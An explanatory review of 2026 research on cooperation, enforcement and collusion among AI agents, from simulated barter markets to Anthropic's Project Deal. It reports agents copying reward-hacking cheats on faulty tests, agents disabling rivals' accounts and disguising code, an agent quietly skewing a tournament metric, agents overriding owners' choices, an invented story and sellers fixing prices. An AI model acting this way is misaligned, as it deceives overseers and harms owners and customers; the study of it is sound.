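Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, built a barter market for 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, each instructed to maximise its own payoff. Each agent could make only one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either other good raised it by 3. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each other good ended the round with a payoff of 4, while one that couldn't trade gained nothing. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing.

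Each market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen added four programs that always defect. They added four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, when these programs made up nearly half the market. The table gives the honest agents' average total payoff over all rounds.

| Rule | How it works | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | If both sides delegate a trade, the program guarantees the exchange | 1,556 |
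| Changing partners | Agents see reputation scores and can cut links to defectors | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program watches all trades, then warns, fines and finally suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| No added rule | Agents can talk and remember past partners | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays its partner 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on each agent's trades | 1,105 |
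| Court | A complaint costs 1; a guilty defector pays 5 and the victim receives 3 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | Any agent can spend 1 to make another lose 3 | 685 |

The mediator charged no fee, and agents used it for 58 per cent of their trades. Contracts did much worse than in CoopEval, where they had the highest average score. A CoopEval contract applied to every player's actions in the game, but in this market agents had to propose, review and sign a new one for each deal. With contracts, agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with no added rule, and they broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due.

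Ng and Shen argue that paid punishment failed because each agent left it to others, and that the filing fee discouraged complaints to the court. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents who ignored these options would have earned about as much as in the market with no added rule. In the first 50 rounds, before the hard-coded defectors arrived, agents earned 189 with paid punishment and 206 with the court, compared with 318 with no added rule. They must have lost payoff by punishing each other or by trading less.

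The regulator also punished agents after the event, but no agent had to start a case or pay for it. The market with the regulator did slightly better than the one with no added rule, so the comparison is stronger evidence against punishment that victims have to organise than against punishment in general.

Ng and Shen ran each rule only once. When they replaced the hard-coded defectors in the mediator's market with language-model saboteurs, the first version of the saboteurs accidentally raised the honest agents' total to 1,773. That increase is larger than the gap between the mediator and the second-best rule, so differences of 100 or 200 points may be due to chance.

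The most effective saboteurs lowered the total to 1,350. They couldn't cheat in a trade the mediator guaranteed, but the mediator couldn't make agents want to trade, so the saboteurs tried to stop honest agents from trading with each other. They cited a real trade and then made an accusation nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. In the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

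### Refusing a crime or proving it afterwards

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared prevention and punishment in a simulated town of ten agents, across four preregistered studies with 79 runs in total. Each agent took one turn per game hour and could use 39 tools, including four for committing crimes (punching, intimidation, theft and arson). In some versions, every action was a signed entry in a shared record, and a fixed rule checked each entry before the action took effect.

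Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and all three designed the rule system that runs on it. They published their code and data and reported every run. All the agents used the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because Grok agents had been very violent in an earlier simulated town. One agent, called Anchor, committed 90 per cent of the crimes in the second study and 86 per cent in the third. Its profile included instructions to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations".

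Under strict prevention, the rule blocked all four criminal tools. Over 18 runs it stopped 341 attempts, and no agent committed a crime. The absence of crime follows from the design, because none of the criminal tools could work. Signing every action without blocking any had no clear effect on crime.

In one run of a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching, so the rule has to cover every harmful action, not just the most common one. The rule can block a tool, but it can't detect misleading content in permitted messages.

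To test punishment, the researchers let victims and witnesses report crimes. Agents reported about one crime in ten when they had to go to a police station to do so, and about one in three in the third study, where they could report from anywhere.

| Third study, five runs of each kind | Witness evidence | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes by Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
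| Crimes reported | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |

The difference in how often reports were proven is largely built into the experiment. For witness evidence, the program decided at random whether a report succeeded, using the rates at which police in New South Wales, Australia, resolve similar crimes. With the signed record, the program counted every report that matched a crime as proven. The agents' prompts also differed, since one stated that a reported crime "is always proven" and the other only that it might be, and that warning alone may have reduced crime.

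The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or the agent's next turn. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this result mostly describes one agent with a profile that rewards conflict.

The sanctions were also too small. Intimidation, the most common crime, gained an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its pay from work, and a proven report lost it 210. When agents report a third of crimes, the usual formula for fines gives an expected penalty of about 69 points with certain proof and 34 with witness evidence, both less than the 80 gained. With certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Reporting was also risky, as offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

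### When the enforcer or the witness lies

In the first three studies, an honest program ran the town. For the fourth, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and made one organisation the host. In some runs, the host allowed its own agents' crimes, deleted them from the log and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents.

| Who checked actions and reports | Crimes | False reports upheld |
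|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | None filed |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All organisations, none cheating | 0 | None filed |
| All organisations, one cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints. The other organisations' agents still filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, and no agent proposed removing a member of the host's organisation, so the agents gave the host no reason to become honest.

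With the shared record, an action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's own accepted it, so one honest organisation was enough to stop another's crime. But a dishonest organisation could use the same rule to block legitimate actions. The experiment didn't test this, because its cheating organisation handled the others' actions correctly. The agents also couldn't attack the protocol itself. An honest central host prevented crime just as well, so the shared record is worth its extra complexity only if the parties have reason to distrust the host.

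An honest enforcer can still receive false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated competing agents, half of them trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the competition or to reporting. Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target from the game. In a social media marketing contest and a contest between chatbots, the badly trained agents filed false reports against rivals, and honest agents were removed almost as fast as badly trained ones. In a shared fishery, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

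The most reliable remedy combined checks on reports with a reliability score for each reporter. If v is the number of reports that a check has confirmed and f the number it has found false, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

With k = 3, a new reporter's score starts at 2/3, then falls to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. Reports from agents with low scores are less likely to trigger a check. The growing penalty matters because an agent under a fixed one could keep a steady score while mixing true and false reports. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 tests. Removing an agent after one false report worked better against agents instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that made mistakes.

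Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer could escape a bad score by slightly modifying a sanctioned model and releasing it as a new agent.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Two firms that divide a market are also cooperating, but at their customers' expense. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied this with two firms run by language models. In each round, each firm decides how much of two products to make. Each has a cost advantage in a different product.

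In the earlier experiment that they replicated, each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity, and a unit costs 40 or 50 to make. A firm can compete in both products, at the quantities that are an equilibrium when both firms do so, or make only its cheaper product, at the monopoly quantity. The firm choosing the row earns:

| | Other firm makes one product | Other firm makes both |
|---|---|---|
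| Makes one product | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Makes both products | 1,889 | 1,444 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms cooperate by dividing the market. Dividing it raises the price from about 63 to 70, but the table doesn't include the customers' payoffs. A contract or mediator that helped the firms cooperate would make the customers worse off.

The researchers compared markets with no rule, markets where the firms' prompts banned collusion, and markets with an automatic regulator. The regulator monitors the quantities for signs of collusion, such as firms moving in step or each specialising in one product. It first warns a firm, then fines it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and can finally suspend it for five rounds. Firms can regain good standing by competing again.

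In this example, collusion earns each firm an extra 356 per round. The lowest fine takes 630 from a profit of 1,800, so it offsets the gain from collusion if a colluding firm pays it in at least 57 per cent of rounds.

| Rule | Average severity of collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Regulator | 1.8 | 5.6% |

Each row covers 90 runs across six combinations of three models. The regulator reduced collusion in all six combinations, but the written ban increased it when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms.

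Punishment worked better here than against Anchor. The firms had instructions to maximise profit, the fines reduced it, and the regulator didn't have to wait for a report. Preventing collusion in advance would also have been difficult, because any single quantity is a legitimate choice and the harm appears only in the pattern over many rounds.

To recognise that pattern, a regulator needs to know what the firms would do if they competed. With the numbers above, the cheaper producer would make 64 per cent of its product even under full competition, so a regulator that punished any specialisation would penalise innocent firms. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore measured collusion by how far the market departed from the competitive equilibrium.

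This test doesn't depend on what the agents intended. That is an advantage because it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the usual sense, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) likewise defines collusion by harm to other agents or outsiders, and leaves the platform's operator to judge what counts as harm. An operator that earns a commission from the colluding firms would be a poor judge. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation. They also warn that no benchmark will work for every kind of task, that nobody yet knows what competition should look like in some new uses of AI, and that harsh penalties could discourage useful cooperation.

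The regulator's success is also less certain than it appears from the table, because the regulator punished some of the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion. Two firms could each make both products but agree to make less of each, which would keep prices high while the market looked competitive by these measures. Total profits fell by 16 per cent under the regulator, but this doesn't show that customers paid less, because fines may account for part of the fall.

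### Cheating by example

The written ban barely changed how the firms behaved, but examples set by other agents can have a much larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One test in each problem was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid forbade the agents from writing code just to pass that test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

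Seven per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could see each other's earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, 68 per cent of agents copied it despite a note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test.

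Agents need to know who defected in order to avoid or punish them, but a public record of bad behaviour may also teach agents how to defect. This risk doesn't arise in a prisoner's dilemma, where every agent already knows how. When cheating takes skill, a platform could publish the offender's name and withhold the method. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

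Honest examples also offered little protection against cheating. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each of several networks of 256. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14 per cent of the time, while agents with an empty record almost never did. A norm that depends on example may therefore weaken if agents can see that following it leads to failure.

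Warnings from the honest agents worked better, holding cheating to 12 per cent in the networks, but their effect depended on timing. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it showed that the system had. A platform that relies on agents to uphold a norm should therefore let them object before it approves the work.

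The effect also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The cheats didn't reduce a teammate's payoff, so the experiments don't show that agents would copy a defector that exploits its partner.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record. They cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore prevent most of this carry-over, as long as the cheat isn't still in the files they share.

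## Agents in real use

Published records of AI agents making agreements on behalf of real people are rare, and most come from small trials in which nobody had much reason to break a deal.

### A market among colleagues

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend in a marketplace on Slack. Without consulting the employees, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

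The agents only made the agreements, while the employees met to hand over the goods and Anthropic settled the money by adjusting each person's $100 for what they had bought and sold. This meant that no agent could take a payment and keep the goods, which was possible in Ng and Shen's simulated market. A seller who backed out would also have had to face a colleague. The trial is therefore good evidence that agents can find trades people will carry out, but weak evidence about whether their agreements would hold between strangers.

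The problems were mostly in the terms of the deals. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, led to real exchanges. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so the people with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage, and a commitment device would still have held them to the worse terms.

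An agent can also commit its owner to something the owner doesn't need. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another agent invented a story about moving to a new home while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. The day out went ahead, but if the agent had been selling goods and had invented a detail about them, it could have cheated the buyer.

Agents' limited knowledge of their owners was also the main weakness in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and their agents traded the books to find each employee one they would enjoy. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent's ranking of ten books matched the owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A bad match matters little when the books are free. If agents could bind their owners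 to large purchases, the owners would need some way to cancel, which would make the agreements less reliable for the other side.

Some products already bring different people's agents together. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, mention a DoorDash tool that lets several agents add food to one group order. Their own tests used simulated users, and in all four settings the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The researchers also tried a remedy that needed no promise from any agent, which was to make agents read their messages before they could order. More of the failed group orders succeeded with this rule than when the task was just repeated.

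### A tournament to end a conflict

The agents in the two office markets had little cause for conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a laboratory test inspired by behaviour in real deployment. Three copies of the same model had four hours to convert one program to three different languages, and at first they didn't know about each other.

The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Claude Mythos 5 ended 98 per cent of its 120 runs in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce.

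In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each language. In one run, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their assigned languages.

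The agreement, which Anthropic calls a "self-negotiated commitment device", was closer to a promise that the losers kept, since neither faced a penalty for restarting its own version. It ended a destructive conflict without an outside enforcer, but the winner had helped skew the terms in its own favor. A random draw, like the joint lottery in Kalai and colleagues' theory, would have been harder to manipulate.

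The losing agents also gave up a choice that belonged to their owners. In real use, two owners would have lost the language they had asked for, though neither had agreed to a tournament. In many of the other truces, agents avoided this by explaining the conflict and asking a person to intervene.

Agents in working systems have also cooperated without any commitment device, sometimes when nobody wanted them to. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, discuss incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, often at the expense of an individual agent's task. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence that any agent in one such swarm tried to report or stop the cooperation.

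### How developers want models to treat other agents

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its models. By default, Claude should treat the agents it works with as colleagues and show them "reasonable good faith". It should stay suitably guarded, adjust to how the other agents behave, and refuse to join in anything illicit. It should treat instructions from an agent with no authority over it only as information. These limits also apply when the other agents are copies of Claude. One test for a message between agents is whether the people in charge would approve of it if they fully understood it.

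OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, deals more with instructions than with goodwill. In its 2025 versions, text from tools, files and quotations has "no authority by default", though a user or developer can grant it some. An offer from another firm's agent usually arrives as such text, so the model may consider the offer but shouldn't obey instructions hidden in it.

Claude's default resembles tit-for-tat more than unconditional cooperation, because it starts with goodwill and allows Claude to withdraw it. But another firm's agent can't rely on this default as a commitment, because it usually can't verify which model it is dealing with or what private instructions the owner has added.

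Training a model on such a document doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. The Claude models in the conversion test began by suspecting the other agents instead of assuming good faith. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight competing sellers could talk privately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The rule against illicit cooperation should have protected customers. A test based on the approval of the sellers' owners wouldn't, because the owners might well approve of these messages.

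An agent that bases its good faith on others' conduct must also be able to notice bad conduct. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four other agents. One of the four lied at a fixed rate. The deciding agent was not warned, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

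### Tools that can enforce a deal

Owners who can't rely on good faith need outside enforcement. If a stranger's agent offers the folding bicycle for $65, each of the following tools could secure part of the sale.

| Tool | Promise it can enforce | Promise it can't enforce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | The seller's agent won't trade under another firm's name | The seller will describe the bicycle honestly | Some websites recognise agents by their signatures; a shared system across platforms is still a proposal |
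| Signed payment authority | The buyer's agent won't spend more than $70 | The agent will buy something its owner wants | In use for some online purchases |
| Escrow | The buyer's money will be there when the bicycle arrives | The brakes will work, unless somebody inspects them | Long in use between people and firms; agents can use the same services |
| Smart contract | A digital payment will go through once the agreed conditions hold | The seller will deliver a physical bicycle | In use for digital assets |
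| Trusted hardware | The seller will run the program it has declared | That program will bargain honestly | In use to protect data in the cloud; proving agents' commitments to each other is still a proposal |

A digital signature proves that the sender of a message holds a particular secret key. ChatGPT's agent, released in July 2025, signed its web requests so that sites could recognise it. A similar idea is used to limit what an agent may spend. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced payment tokens that work only for a given seller, amount and period. The same month, Google announced a protocol in which the agent's owner signs the terms of a purchase in advance. These limits prevent overspending instead of punishing it afterwards, but they wouldn't have stopped the purchase of a second snowboard.

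In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. Anthropic did something similar in Project Deal, holding everyone's budget until the end. Escrow works less well when the buyer and seller disagree about quality. If the third party always believes the buyer, a dishonest buyer can keep the goods and get a refund, and if it always believes the seller, a dishonest seller can get paid for defective goods.

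A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Those computers run the published code, so the parties know what code is running for this program. If two agents trade digital assets, the contract can guarantee that both transfers happen or neither does. It can't verify the delivery of a physical item such as a bicycle, so somebody has to report it, and that person may lie. The contract also restricts only what the agents do with the assets it controls.

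Trusted hardware comes closest to what program equilibrium requires. A protected part of a chip signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, which others can check. If the program is short, like Tennenholtz's or DUPOC, the other agent can work out what it will do. If it is a large language model, the other agent can verify which model is running but not how it will act. Researchers with physical access to such chips have extracted their signing keys, and an owner that hosts its own agent has that access. A host that neither side controls would reduce this risk.

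A dispute that these tools can't settle has to go to somebody with authority over both sides. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose designing agent markets deliberately, including how far to separate them from the human economy. Otherwise, they expect these markets to emerge spontaneously and remain closely connected to the human economy.

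Nearly every US state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap when it wrote, after Project Deal, that legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf don't exist yet. But the law's drafters had much simpler software in mind, and the law doesn't settle every question about an agent that invents facts or misreads its owner's wishes.

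### Whose reputation is it?

Reputation can work without an enforcer, but only if a bad record hurts whoever decides to defect. Language models made poor use of reputation in CoopEval, even though each agent there kept a single record. Real agents are harder to track. Perrault and Wilder point out that an owner can copy, branch or fine-tune an agent, and that an agent may have no single successor.

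Suppose an owner runs 100 copies of an agent with a good record, and each copy shuts down after one deal. In the standard example, a copy that defects gains 1 and never faces the consequences, because its continuation probability is effectively zero. It has a reason to cooperate only if it cares about the record that later copies will inherit. Perrault and Wilder warn that repeated play may not sustain cooperation if agents don't care about that record.

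Resetting an agent under a new name also weakens the threat of retaliation. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a defector loses 4 on average from permanent retaliation. But if it can buy a clean name for a fee f, and pays only when another round follows, its expected loss is 0.8f. The fee must therefore exceed 1.25 to outweigh the gain of 1 from defecting. A platform could instead distrust all new names, but honest newcomers would then lose business too.

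An owner could also earn a good record with an expensive model, then keep the agent's name but switch to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. Partners might not notice for some time, just as the participants in Project Deal didn't notice which model had represented them.

One remedy is to attach an agent's record to its owner. A firm keeps its reputation when its staff change, and if it would lose customers over a bad record, it has a reason to choose its agents carefully. This requires verifying owners' identities and making it hard for them to escape a bad record by setting up a new firm. Partners also need to predict how the current agent will behave, so they need a second record for each combination of model and instructions.

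That second record could be quite informative, because copies tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them chose the same name for a code branch. This similarity means they can also fail together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

Even an accurate record may not predict behaviour in a new situation. Perrault and Wilder find that current models can behave very differently when the same task is described differently. They therefore try to establish why a model cooperates. In one experiment they propose, the researcher varies whether the other agent will learn what the model chose. If the model cooperates less when its choice stays secret, it was cooperating at least partly for what it might get in return.

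One study tested frontier models in a simulated economy where each agent paid 10 credits per round to keep running and shut down if its balance fell below zero. The models' reasons for cooperating differed substantially. Two agents with equally good records may therefore behave very differently in a one-off deal that nobody else will hear about.
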